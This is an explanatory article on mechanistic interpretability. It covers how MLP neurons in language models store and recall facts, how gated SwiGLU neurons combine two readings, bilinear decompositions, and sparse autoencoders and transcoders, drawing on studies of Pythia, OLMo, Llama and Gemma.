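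If this is how the model works, every neuron reads the names directly, and the five layers could work side by side as one wide layer. To test this, the researchers cut the connections between pairs of layers by replacing what one passes to another with its average. Performance clearly dropped, especially when they cut connections from layer 2, so later layers seem to use the results of earlier ones. But cutting these connections could hurt performance even if layer 2 computed nothing about the athlete. For example, if layer 2 doubled the surname vector for every name, later layers would rely on the doubled version.

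The hypothesis also implies that a neuron for Michael Jordan should matter equally for every fact about him that the model can recall. The researchers found nine such facts. They set each neuron in the five layers, one at a time, to its average value and recorded how much this changed the log probability of each answer. The neurons' effects correlated very weakly between facts, except for a moderate correlation between the year Jordan entered the NBA draft (1984) and an Olympic year (1992), perhaps because both answers are years.

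A third test looked for the neurons that combine the two names. Let A mean "the first name is Michael" and B "the surname is Jordan", and write E for a neuron's average activation. The researchers calculated

E(A and B) − E(A, not B) − E(B, not A) + E(neither)

A perfect AND gate scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A neuron that adds up evidence from the two names without a threshold scores 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and an OR gate scores −1. The researchers compared this score before and after each neuron's GELU to distinguish neurons that compute an AND from neurons that pass on one computed earlier. In the median case, the GELUs of the neurons that directly affect the readout accounted for only about 23% of the combined effect, so most of the combining must have happened in earlier neurons. The researchers warn that this calculation involved many subjective choices.

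The result for the nine Jordan facts is probably the most damaging to the hypothesis, because the test is so simple. It also seems to conflict with Yona and colleagues' finding of a neuron for Barack Obama that affects several facts about him. One neuron with a large effect on all nine Jordan facts would have pushed the correlations up, so Pythia 2.8B probably has no such neuron for Jordan. But Yona and colleagues didn't test Pythia, and even in the Qwen model where their effects were strongest, neurons for only 26 of the 48 people passed their test, compared with 56 of the 82 places. Some of those 26 people have one-word names, such as Paul and Peter, which don't require the model to combine a first name with a surname.

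### The baseball neuron

The athlete study found one neuron with a clear role in identifying baseball players. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 activates more strongly for a random baseball player than for a random player of another sport 89.3% of the time (chance is 50%). It also makes the model more likely to answer "baseball". Fixing its activation at its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, so the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 85% to 75%. Setting the activation to zero, which also removes the neuron's usual output, lowered that probability to about 57%.

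The neuron's reading and writing weights point in partly the same direction, so part of what it does is strengthen an answer that earlier layers have already computed. But when the researchers removed the directions associated with the answer from its reading weights, the neuron still picked out baseball players fairly well, at 83%.

This neuron is about as close as the study came to finding one with a single question and its answer. However, the question is about a whole sport, and the model usually gets the answer right without this neuron. The label is also incomplete, because on Wikipedia text the neuron responded to "External" in "External links" and to "goal" in "goalkeeping".

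### Scrambling the names before looking them up

The researchers' other hypothesis starts from a problem with adding the two names together. Write M and T for the vectors of the first names Michael and Tim, J and D for the surnames Jordan and Duncan, and k for a neuron's key. Then

k · (M + J) + k · (T + D) = k · (M + D) + k · (T + J)

If Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both put the neuron above its threshold, their two inputs to the neuron add up to more than twice the threshold. The inputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan have the same total, because they combine the same four names, so at least one of them must also be above the threshold. A single neuron that takes the summed names as input therefore can't activate for both players without also activating for at least one of the mixed-up names.

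Earlier layers could solve this by first turning every full name into its own vector, nearly perpendicular to those of all other names. Computer scientists call this kind of scrambling hashing. A later neuron could then add up the scrambled vectors of any set of players, so one neuron could represent basketball players and another people who play in Chicago. These later neurons would fit the neuron-level reading quite well, but their questions would be about a scrambled code rather than the names themselves.

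Two results contradict the strong form of the hypothesis, pure scrambling, which would remove all information about the sport until the lookup begins. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 80% of the names and tested it on the rest, layer by layer. It was right about 50% of the time on the summed names, before any of the five layers had run, and its accuracy then rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The MLP layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, though pure scrambling should treat both alike.

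The evidence supports a weaker claim: training seems to make the MLP layers mix names together more than random layers would. If a layer only added up contributions from each name, the midpoint of its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would equal the midpoint for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The researchers measured the distance between such midpoints on a scale from 0 (purely additive) to 1 (no closer than for unrelated names). The trained layers mostly scored between 0.6 and 0.7, and layers with randomly shuffled weights scored between 0.2 and 0.4. But any nonlinear layer does some mixing, so this doesn't show that mixing is the early layers' main job.

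Another test was inconclusive about whether the baseball neuron looks up information specific to each player. The researchers removed from each athlete's vector everything in the space spanned by the other athletes' vectors, and the neuron could still identify baseball players slightly better than chance, at about 60%. This first seemed to be evidence of such a lookup, but the researchers later realised that the other athletes' vectors are noisy, so some of a shared "plays baseball" direction could survive the removal.

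The researchers think the early layers may mostly scramble names while also picking up hints of the sport, which later layers strengthen. They found this version of the hypothesis extremely hard to falsify. It doesn't identify which neurons combine which names, or explain how any particular athlete's sport gets into the weights.

### Facts that follow no pattern

In a more philosophical follow-up, the Google DeepMind researchers argue that there may be little more to find. They contrast features of a single example, such as "is Michael Jordan", with features that many examples share, such as "the first name is George". Researchers usually explain a network by breaking its computation into steps that each produce shared features relevant to the task. For example, an image classifier may detect edges before objects.

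Pure memorisation has no such steps. If a shared feature of names helped to predict the sport, the model could use it to make good guesses about new athletes, and the task would no longer be pure memorisation. We can always describe a neuron exactly as a list of athletes with weights, such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. The network's output is then a sum of such lists. But the lists don't correspond to anything simpler, so a complete explanation just repeats the table of athletes and sports.

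If the three sports are equally common and names give no clue to them, recording the sports of 1,500 athletes takes about 2,400 bits. No explanation of the neurons can predict all 1,500 answers with less information.

The neurons could still be readable even if this argument is right. A layer with one neuron per athlete, for example, would be pure memorisation and easy to read. The argument removes a reason to expect neat intermediate steps, but it doesn't show whether training produces a tidy table or a tangled one. The athlete task also isn't pure memorisation, since the names alone gave 50% accuracy. The researchers compare such tasks to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works and the model has to memorise exceptions such as "children". One could hope to find the rule inside the network, but not a simple reason for each exception.

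### Looking up the subject, then extracting the answer

The athlete study fits a broader account of factual recall. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied about 1,200 facts in each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. An example is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". They found that recall mostly happens in three steps:

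1. Early MLP layers add many facts about the subject to the residual stream at its last token.
2. Attention carries information about the relation, such as "is owned by", to the end of the prompt.
3. Attention in later layers uses the relation to extract the right fact from the subject's vector.

To study the first step, the researchers projected the subject's vector onto the vocabulary and measured what share of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For Iron Man, the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at the subject's token cut it by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

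The evidence for the third step comes from what attention layers wrote at the end of the prompt. In 68.2% of queries to GPT-2, the answer was the top word in at least one attention layer's output, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Before attention extracted it, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words in the subject's vector, so attention doesn't merely copy the top-ranked word.

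In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the word "sport" comes after the name. The model processes text from left to right, so the MLP layers at the name can't use that word and have to supply his sport along with anything else that might be useful. On this account, the question they answer is closer to "who is this?", and a different part of the model handles "which sport?" several layers later.

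Some of the answer may come from attention heads rather than MLP layers. In 30.2% of the cases where GPT-2's attention extracted the answer, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose own weights link the subject to that answer. The figure was 39.3% in GPT-J. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) likewise found several independent mechanisms that each add to the right answer's score.

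### Newer models

Some newer results complicate the division between looking up and extracting. Hochman and colleagues found that the subject's vector usually had the information needed for the answer by about layer 5 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 in Qwen3 8B, which agrees with an early lookup. But when they gave the later layers only this finished vector, and gave all earlier layers information about a different subject, Llama failed on 44.5% of the facts and Qwen on 56%. For those facts, the rest of the model also seems to need earlier versions of the subject's vector, so recall isn't always a completed lookup followed by extraction.

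Layers can also matter together when none of them matters much alone. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that in a model that fills in blanks, restoring any single MLP layer recovered at most about 0.03 on the paper's measure of recall. Restoring MLP layers 1 to 8 together recovered 0.781, more than three times the sum of eight separate effects of 0.03. Restoring the first attention layer as well raised this to 0.943.

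The roles of attention and MLP layers in recalling facts may differ between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the earlier tracing experiments on 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*. Early MLP layers had the largest effects in GPT and Llama models, but early attention had larger effects in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. They conclude that the Qwen models store facts in early attention.

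That conclusion may be too strong. In the athlete study, removing early attention was catastrophic even though it only brought the names together. A large effect from early attention in Qwen could have the same explanation. One of Choe and colleagues' tests also disagreed with the others, since blocking the early attention layers reduced the effect only slightly.

The early lookup can also fail to start. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) compares language models with the LLaVA models built on them to answer questions about images. The language models used early MLP layers at the subject's tokens, but the LLaVA models didn't. If a model recognises the person in a picture only after those layers have run, it can make little use of the facts stored in their weights.

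An MLP layer may be able to recall facts without storing them. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on made-up facts. Each subject's vector came to contain the sum of all its answers, and the MLP learned to select the one that matched the relation in the question. When the researchers froze the MLP and gave the subjects suitable new vectors, it could still select the right answers for an entirely new set of facts. Its weights therefore held a general method for selecting answers rather than the facts themselves.

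In these experiments, each subject was a single token with its own vector. Pythia has no single vector for Michael Jordan, only one for each of his names, so the model must combine them before selection can begin. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that real models may form such combined vectors in their intermediate layers, with later layers doing only the selection. The early MLP layers would still have to combine the names, and the athlete study couldn't explain how they do that.

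## Gated neurons, which test two directions at once

Each neuron in Pythia 2.8B, the model in the athlete study, takes one reading of the residual stream. Most recent models instead use gated neurons, which take two readings and multiply them. This changes both the question and the answer. A gated neuron can test for two things much more strictly than a ReLU neuron can. Its activation can also be strongly negative, in which case it subtracts its value from the residual stream instead of adding it.

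### Two readings and one product

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several gated designs in place of the usual MLP layer. In these designs each neuron has two sets of reading weights, a gate vector G and an up vector U, and one value v. With g = G · x and u = U · x, the layer computes

y = Σᵢ Swish(gᵢ) uᵢ vᵢ

where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). Swish is close to z when z is large and positive, close to zero when z is very negative, and slightly negative in between, with a minimum of about −0.28. This design is called SwiGLU. GeGLU is the same except that it uses GELU, which has a similar shape.

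The layer's output is still exactly a sum of one contribution per neuron, but each neuron now has two keys instead of one.

Each gated neuron also needs more weights, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of parameters the same. The gated models were still better at filling in missing text, with a log-perplexity (lower is better) of 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.633 for GeGLU, against 1.677 for ReLU. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". In *Divine Benevolence is an x²*, Queiruga argues that the improvement comes from the squared term that appears when a layer multiplies two readings. On function-fitting problems, this term makes the error shrink with the cube of the number of parameters, compared with the square for ordinary MLPs.

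Llama, Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Yi models use SwiGLU, and Google's Gemma models use GeGLU. *Prox* (2026) says SwiGLU is still the most widely used gated design.

A few values show how a SwiGLU neuron behaves:

| Gate reading g | Up reading u | Swish(g) | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1.76 | 3.52 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.76 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 1.76 | −3.52 |
| −2 | 2 | −0.24 | −0.48 |
| −2 | −2 | −0.24 | 0.48 |

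The gate mostly controls how strongly the neuron responds, and the up reading controls the sign. When g is negative, the gate is nearly shut, but a little of the up reading still gets through with its sign reversed.

### A stricter AND

In the ReLU version of the Michael Jordan neuron, twice the usual amount of "Michael" could make up for a missing "Jordan". A gated neuron can read "Michael" with its gate vector and "Jordan" with its up vector. If either reading is zero, the product is zero, however large the other is.

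| Input | M·x | J·x | ReLU neuron with bias −1 | SwiGLU neuron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Michael Jordan, at half strength | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 (missed) | 0.16 |
| Michael Jordan, at double strength | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.52 |
| "Michael" alone, at double strength | 2 | 0 | 1 (false positive) | 0 |
| "Michael" at four times strength, with a trace of "Jordan" | 4 | 0.1 | 3.1 (false positive) | 0.39 |

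The gated neuron can do this without a bias, which is useful because Shazeer left the biases out and some models, such as OLMo, have none. Unlike the ReLU neuron, it also doesn't need the strength of each name to stay within a narrow range.

The product has its own weaknesses. Doubling both readings multiplies the activation by almost five, so the strength of the answer varies a lot with that of the input. In the last row, interference from some other feature could produce the trace of "Jordan", which a very strong "Michael" then multiplies into more than half the normal response. The neuron also has only two readings, so to test for ten conditions it would have to add several together within each reading, which would bring back the trouble with sums. A gated neuron is therefore good at detecting a conjunction of two conditions of almost any strength, but not a conjunction of ten.

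A gated neuron can also respond to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan but not to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, which a neuron with a single reading of the summed names can't do. Suppose the gate vector is T + J and the up vector is M + D, so that the gate reading is "Tim or Jordan" and the up reading is "Michael or Duncan". Both real players have gate and up readings of 1, which give an activation of 0.73. Michael Duncan has readings of 0 and 2, Tim Jordan has 2 and 0, and both give an activation of zero. The neuron does this without an earlier layer scrambling the names. This arithmetic doesn't show that training finds such neurons, but it makes the reasons for expecting a scrambling stage in Pythia weaker in a gated model.

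### Answers with a minus sign

A ReLU neuron can only add its value, in varying amounts, but a gated neuron can also subtract it just as strongly. Suppose the gate reads "athlete", the up reading is positive for signs of basketball and negative for signs of baseball, and the value is "basketball minus baseball". The neuron then promotes basketball for some athletes and baseball for others, which would take two neurons in a ReLU layer.

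The sign of a value therefore can't be interpreted on its own. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of both the up vector and the value leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. A list of the words that a value promotes and suppresses can have the two groups swapped for half of the neuron's strong activations.

Reading only the most positive examples is risky for the same reason. One neuron in OLMo-7B predicts the word "when" if its activation is negative. In a sample of 20 million tokens, its activations ranged from −6.14 to 2.67. Someone who looked only at the positive examples would see the neuron suppressing "when" and miss the stronger negative activations that predict it.

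### Using both readings to check one thing

Gerstner and Schütze compared the gate and up vectors of neurons in 12 models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In every model, the two vectors were close to perpendicular for most neurons, as measured by the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If training had made the two vectors nearly the same, multiplying their readings would achieve little.

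Two perpendicular vectors can test for the same thing. In two dimensions, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but (1, 1) has a cosine of about 0.71 with each, so a neuron with (1, 0) and (0, 1) as its reading vectors can use both to detect (1, 1). Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. It makes detection more precise, because a neuron whose two vectors were both (1, 0) would respond strongly to half of the plane, while the neuron with perpendicular vectors responds strongly and positively only in the quarter where both readings are positive.

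For example, the gate and up vectors of one neuron in layer 29 of OLMo-7B have a cosine of −0.03, yet when the researchers projected each vector onto the vocabulary, "here" was among the top words for both. The neuron promotes "there", and it activated most strongly in the sample on "here or", just before "there".

It's much less clear how common double checking is. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the width of OLMo-7B's residual stream, typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so unrelated gate and up vectors would also be nearly perpendicular. The cosines from the 12 models therefore fit two unrelated tests as well as they fit double checking. The evidence that both tests concern one concept comes from a few neurons that the researchers examined by hand.

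Some of those neurons are hard to explain this way. One in layer 30 activates on "Philippines", but one of its reading vectors projects onto words for authorities and researchers, and the other onto words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly". The researchers couldn't explain how these words relate to the Philippines.

Gate readings also call for caution because a single number can reflect any of several things in the text. Avrahamy and colleagues split the gate vector of one neuron in Gemma-2-2B-it into several parts, including ones related to time, negation, and programming graphical interfaces. For each part, sentences written to match it activated the neuron more than neutral sentences did.

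### Neurons that write what they read

Gerstner and Schütze compared each neuron's value with its reading vectors and counted a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5 as a clear relation. If the value points along the up vector, they call the neuron an enrichment neuron, because it adds more of what it reads. If the value points the opposite way, they call it a depletion neuron, because it removes what it reads. Most enrichment neurons are "conditional", meaning that the gate vector is roughly perpendicular to the value. Such a neuron reads and writes almost the same direction, and its gate controls when it does so.

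In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons write along a direction they read, and up to half do in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. In OLMo-7B the overall share is about 45%. Depletion becomes more common in the last few layers.

For example, the gate vector, up vector and value of a conditional enrichment neuron in layer 28 of OLMo-7B all project onto "well". When the gate and up readings both indicate that "well" is a likely next word, the activation is positive and the neuron makes "well" still more likely. Its strongest activation was 18.63, on "Oh", in a text that continues with ", well".

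Gerstner and Schütze count this as a case of double checking, but the cosine between the two reading vectors is 0.48, just inside their cut-off for "perpendicular", which they describe as somewhat arbitrary. The two checks overlap considerably, so they aren't independent tests.

A depletion neuron in layer 31 is much harder to summarise. Its value points towards "minus again", a direction that makes "again" less likely. Its gate vector points roughly the same way as its value, and its up vector points roughly the opposite way. The numbers below are illustrative, but the researchers describe all three situations.

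| What the residual stream contains | g | u | Activation | Effect on "again" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A weak expectation of "again" | −1 | 1 | −0.27 | slightly more likely |
| "Minus again" | 1 | −1 | −0.73 | more likely |
| Evidence both for and against "again" | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | less likely |

If the gate and up vectors were exactly opposite, g and u would never have the same sign and the last situation couldn't occur. The vectors' cosine is −0.72, so it can occur. The strongest positive activation was on a full stop just before "Meanwhile". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the neuron stops the model from confusing words like "meanwhile" with the similar "again".

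The strongest negative activations had no obvious connection to "again". One was on "door", in a sentence about doorjambs. The researchers think the neuron may be removing traces of "minus again" that come from superposition with unrelated features.

### What happens to the answer

The "well" neuron has a clear question, whether the next word is likely to be "well", and its answer is "well". It usefully strengthens a prediction the model has already partly made, but it doesn't look up a fact. The "again" neuron is even less like a stored fact. It raises or lowers the amount of "again" depending on what other layers have written, and no single question covers all three situations.

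The quarter of Llama-3.2-3B's neurons that appear to repeat their input may also add something new. The "well" neuron's up vector and its value have a cosine of 0.6, which is very high for vectors with this many dimensions, but 64% of the value's squared length is still orthogonal to the up vector. Related concepts also often have similar directions, so a neuron that reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin" could have a fairly high cosine between the two vectors and still supply a genuine answer. Gerstner and Schütze chose the word "enrichment" partly for this reason, and they suspect that the enrichment neurons in early-middle layers help with the early stage of factual recall.

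A quick look at some layer-4 neurons in OLMo-7B offers a little support. One activates on "Egypt" and promotes "ian", as in "Egyptian". Another activates on "Massachusetts", and its gate vector and sign-reversed value both project onto "Massachusetts" and "Boston". A neuron in layer 29 comes close to a question with a separate answer. Both of its reading vectors have "YouTube" as their top word, and its value suppresses "YouTube" while promoting words such as "subscribe" and "channels".

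All of this is weak evidence about what the neurons do in practice. For the six main case studies, the researchers chose neurons for their unusually readable values, all in the last few layers. By their criteria, only about 0.5% of OLMo-7B's neurons promote or suppress a specific set of words. They also didn't ablate anything, so we don't know whether the model would predict "well" less often without its "well" neuron.

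### What a shut gate does

The labels "enrichment" and "depletion" describe what a neuron does when its gate is open, but most gates are shut most of the time. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) studied ten gated models and found that between 62% and 83% of gate readings in the middle layers were zero or negative.

A shut gate reverses what the neuron does. If a neuron's value vector equals its up vector and both its gate and up readings are 2, it adds 3.52 units of the direction it reads. If the gate reading is −2 instead, it subtracts 0.48 units. Each neuron's effect is small, but many neurons do this at once. In total, a gated MLP layer removes an average of 15% to 46% of a direction present in the residual stream, depending on the model, though it amplifies between a fifth and a third of directions.

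To test whether the negative part of Swish causes the cancellation, Dam and Gopalakrishnan gradually removed it while continuing to train Qwen2.5-0.5B. By the end, the MLP layers no longer cancelled any of what the previous layer had written. In an otherwise identical run with the normal gate, they still cancelled about a third of it. Removing the negative part also raised the model's loss from 2.72 to 2.89.

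Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that an MLP layer cancelled the previous layer's output from a different token at least as strongly as its output from the same token. Much of the cancellation is therefore a general shrinking of whatever the layer reads, produced by thousands of neurons that most people would describe as inactive. Patrawala and colleagues had earlier suggested that one layer writes candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones. Under that explanation, the cancelled material would be a good guide to which answers a model treats as wrong.

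This fits poorly with the neuron-level reading, which treats an inactive neuron as a question answered "no" and assumes the neuron writes nothing. Neurons that weaken what they read may also matter in this state. According to Dam and Gopalakrishnan, a 2026 follow-up by Gerstner and others found that they have a strong effect when their gate readings are negative.

### One direction for each sign

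Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) argue in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that a strongly active gated neuron behaves as though it had a single reading vector. The vector is U + G when the activation is positive and U − G when it is negative.

The argument starts from the gradient, the direction in which a small change to x raises the activation fastest. For an activation a = Swish(g) u, the product rule gives

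∇a = Swish′(g) u G + Swish(g) U

When g is large and positive, Swish(g) is close to g and its slope Swish′(g) is close to 1, so

∇a ≈ u G + g U

If u and g are about equal, this is g (U + G). If u is about −g, it is g (U − G), and moving in the opposite direction, towards G − U, makes the activation more negative. If G and U have the same length, U + G and U − G are perpendicular, so quite separate inputs produce the neuron's positive and negative activations.

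The approximation is good only when the readings match. If G and U are perpendicular and equally long, the exact gradient at (2, 2), which is 2.18 G + 1.76 U, is about 6 degrees away from U + G. At (4, 1), the gradient is 1.05 G + 3.93 U, which is 30 degrees away and points mostly along U.

Shabalin and Piotrowski checked 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B. Among large activations, positive and negative values were about equally common, and the gate reading was usually positive. The average direction for each sign roughly matched the prediction.

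An identity shows what the single direction leaves out:

gu = ¼ [(g + u)² − (g − u)²]

The readings (2, 2), (3, 1) and (4, 0) all have g + u = 4, so a neuron that read only U + G would give all three the same output. Their products are 4, 3 and 0. The second square produces this difference by subtracting more as the two readings grow apart. Without it, a very strong "Michael" could compensate for a missing "Jordan", as it could with the ReLU neuron.

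This account overlaps with double checking, because the vector (1, 1) in the two-dimensional example, which the neuron checks for on both readings, is exactly U + G. Gerstner and Schütze describe the two tests, and Shabalin and Piotrowski describe the input that passes both. The accounts differ in how many concepts to expect. On Shabalin and Piotrowski's account, one neuron has two patterns with opposite outputs, so it makes sense to treat its positive and negative activations as separate units, each with its own label.

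The choice also affects which neurons seem to write what they read. Suppose a neuron's value has a cosine of 0.45 with both G and U, which are perpendicular and equally long. Both cosines are below 0.5, so Gerstner and Schütze would call the neuron's output unrelated to its input. But the value's cosine with U + G is 0.64. If strong positive activations matter most, this neuron writes much of what it reads, and the 25% figure for Llama-3.2-3B may be too low.

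Some evidence suggests that large activations matter most. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, trained small language models. In a model with 30 million parameters, 5% of gate readings were above 0.88, but they accounted for 55% of the total squared activation. Removing the gate's response in that range from the trained model made its predictions much worse.

However, Ge and colleagues also trained models with a gate that rises to a peak and then fades back to zero for large readings. These models reached a loss within about 0.1% of SwiGLU's. The gate's slope is zero at its peak, so the gradient there points along U alone. The rule about U + G therefore depends on the shape of Swish and GELU and doesn't hold for all gated neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski also limit the rule to large activations, and they find that neurons look more polysemantic over a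 broader range of activations.

### Regrouping products into units that aren't neurons

If the gate has no nonlinear function, the activation is gu and the layer is called bilinear. Bilinear layers performed almost as well as SwiGLU in Shazeer's tests, with a log-perplexity of 1.648. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) studies these layers because their weights can be decomposed exactly, without running the model on any text.

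In an ordinary MLP layer, the nonlinearity is the reason to prefer single neurons to mixtures of them. A bilinear layer gives much less reason to. Write M, T, J and D for the readings of the names Michael, Tim, Jordan and Duncan, and suppose that two neurons both write "basketball". One computes MJ and recognises Michael Jordan, and the other computes TD and recognises Tim Duncan. Their sum is

MJ + TD = ½ [(M + T)(J + D) + (M − T)(J − D)]

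The right-hand side is also a pair of neurons. One tests for "Michael or Tim" and "Jordan or Duncan", and the other tests for "Michael rather than Tim" and "Jordan rather than Duncan". Neither is about a particular player, and each responds to Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan as strongly as to the real players, although these errors cancel. The two versions of the layer give identical outputs for every input, so we can't tell from the layer's behaviour which one training has produced, even though the neuron-level reading fits one perfectly and the other not at all.

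Putting Swish back makes the two pairs' outputs differ, but not by much. The original pair gives 0.73 for each real player and zero for the mixed-up names. The regrouped pair gives 0.73 for Michael Jordan, 0.50 for Tim Duncan, zero for Michael Duncan and 0.23 for Tim Jordan. So neurons in a SwiGLU layer are still special, though less so when most of the layer's output comes from large positive gate readings, where Swish is almost a straight line.

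Pearce and colleagues regroup the products systematically. They choose an output direction, such as "basketball", and add up every neuron's contribution to it. The total is a sum of products of pairs of inputs, which they write as xᵀQx, with a symmetric matrix Q. A standard theorem then gives

xᵀQx = Σⱼ λⱼ (eⱼ · x)²

where the eigenvectors eⱼ are perpendicular directions of length one and the eigenvalues λⱼ are their strengths. Each term is a new unit that reads one direction and squares the result. Every neuron in the layer may contribute to it. The sum is exactly equal to the layer's original output in the chosen direction.

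Often only a few of these units matter. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024, *Weight-based Decomposition*) kept ten eigenvectors per digit in small bilinear models trained to recognise handwritten digits, and lost less than 1% in accuracy.

The best example from a language model is in a six-layer network trained on children's stories. One of its outputs, called "not-good", activates after words such as "not" and "never" and promotes positive words such as "good" and "safe". It depends on two kinds of input: features for negation and features that promote negative words such as "bad". Neither has much effect alone, but together they flip the prediction from negative words to positive ones.

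Two eigenvalues stand out for this output, 0.62 and −0.66. The identity for gu produces two squares of equal strength and opposite sign, so this nearly equal pair amounts to one product of two nearly perpendicular readings. The layer therefore contains something very like a gated neuron that tests for "negation" and "negative word", though its parts may be spread over many actual neurons. The match is only approximate. When "not-good" was active, the values computed from the two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.76 with its real activation, and the researchers say they cherry-picked the example.

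The new units aren't guaranteed to be easier to interpret than neurons. Each one squares its reading, so it responds equally to a pattern and to its opposite. In a model of handwritten digits, one eigenvector for the digit 1 responded to strokes with two different slopes, one through its positive part and one through its negative part. The eigenvectors must be perpendicular to each other, but the features a model uses may not be. The method also needs a meaningful output direction to start from. In language models, Pearce and colleagues took these directions from sparse autoencoders, whose features depend on their training text.

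## Whether learned features describe an MLP better than its neurons

Pearce and colleagues borrowed their output directions from sparse autoencoders, which are part of a larger effort to replace neurons with units that a second network learns. Since about 2023, many interpretability researchers have preferred these learned features because so many neurons are polysemantic. More recent comparisons suggest that neurons are better units than researchers had thought, at least when they're strongly active, and that many learned features are close copies of neurons.

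### Sparse autoencoders

If a model stores more features than it has neurons, but only a few are present at once, each list of activations should be a sum of a few directions from a large set. Recovering that set from many examples of the sums is an old problem called dictionary learning. Two papers, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), used a small extra network called a sparse autoencoder for this.

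The network has one hidden unit per feature. Given a vector x, such as the activations of an MLP layer's neurons, unit j computes how strongly its feature is present, and the output is a weighted sum of feature directions dⱼ:

fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ · x + cⱼ), x̂ = b + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ

Training makes the output x̂ resemble the input x while keeping most features inactive. In the version that Templeton and colleagues describe, it minimises

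|x − x̂|² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ |dⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, and λ sets the balance between the two. Without the length |dⱼ| in the penalty, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

The four-neuron layer that stored six facts shows why the penalty helps. The layer's activations for Michael Jordan are (1, 1, 0, 0). An autoencoder with one feature per neuron needs two active features to reconstruct them, for a penalty of 2λ. An autoencoder with one feature per pair of neurons needs only the direction (1, 1, 0, 0), which has length 1.41, so its penalty is 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training leads to the second, whose six features match the six subjects.

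The autoencoder can't remove the interference, though. If the text mentions both Jordan and Ireland, the features for gold and Mozart still activate, as they did in the layer's own readout. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder partly because a more powerful method might recover features that the model itself can't access.

"Towards Monosemanticity" trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and studied a set of 4,096 features in detail. One of the model's neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

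They also found that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose each text contains exactly one of four equally likely features, each feature calls for a different next word, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts the next word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always splits its probability evenly between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron that fires for two features.

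### A transcoder is also a key-value layer

A sparse autoencoder describes a vector but not how the MLP layer computed it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore trained transcoders, which receive the MLP layer's input and imitate its output:

T(x) = b + Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ, zⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ · x + cⱼ)

The training loss is |MLP(x) − T(x)|² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ. Apart from the constant b, T is the same sum over keys and values as an ordinary ReLU layer, with eⱼ as the key and dⱼ as the value, but a transcoder is much wider and sparser. One that Google released for Gemma 3 4B has 262,144 units per layer, compared with the model's 10,240 neurons. In one later layer, about 47 of the transcoder's units are active on a typical token.

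A transcoder can therefore still be read as questions and answers. It replaces the layer's own keys and values, which give the layer's output exactly, with a larger set that approximates that output and may be easier to read.

In the four-neuron example, a transcoder could have one unit for each subject. The Jordan unit's question would match only Jordan, but its answer would have to be "basketball" plus half of each of "Dublin", "Au", "Salzburg" and "bird", because that is what the original layer writes for Jordan. A transcoder that left out the four halves would be easier to read but less accurate.

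Dunefsky and colleagues wanted units whose behaviour they could describe for all inputs, not just one. An experiment on one sentence might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames would activate it too. With a transcoder, one can compare a unit's key with the vector of every word in the vocabulary. For one unit in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the best matches included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".

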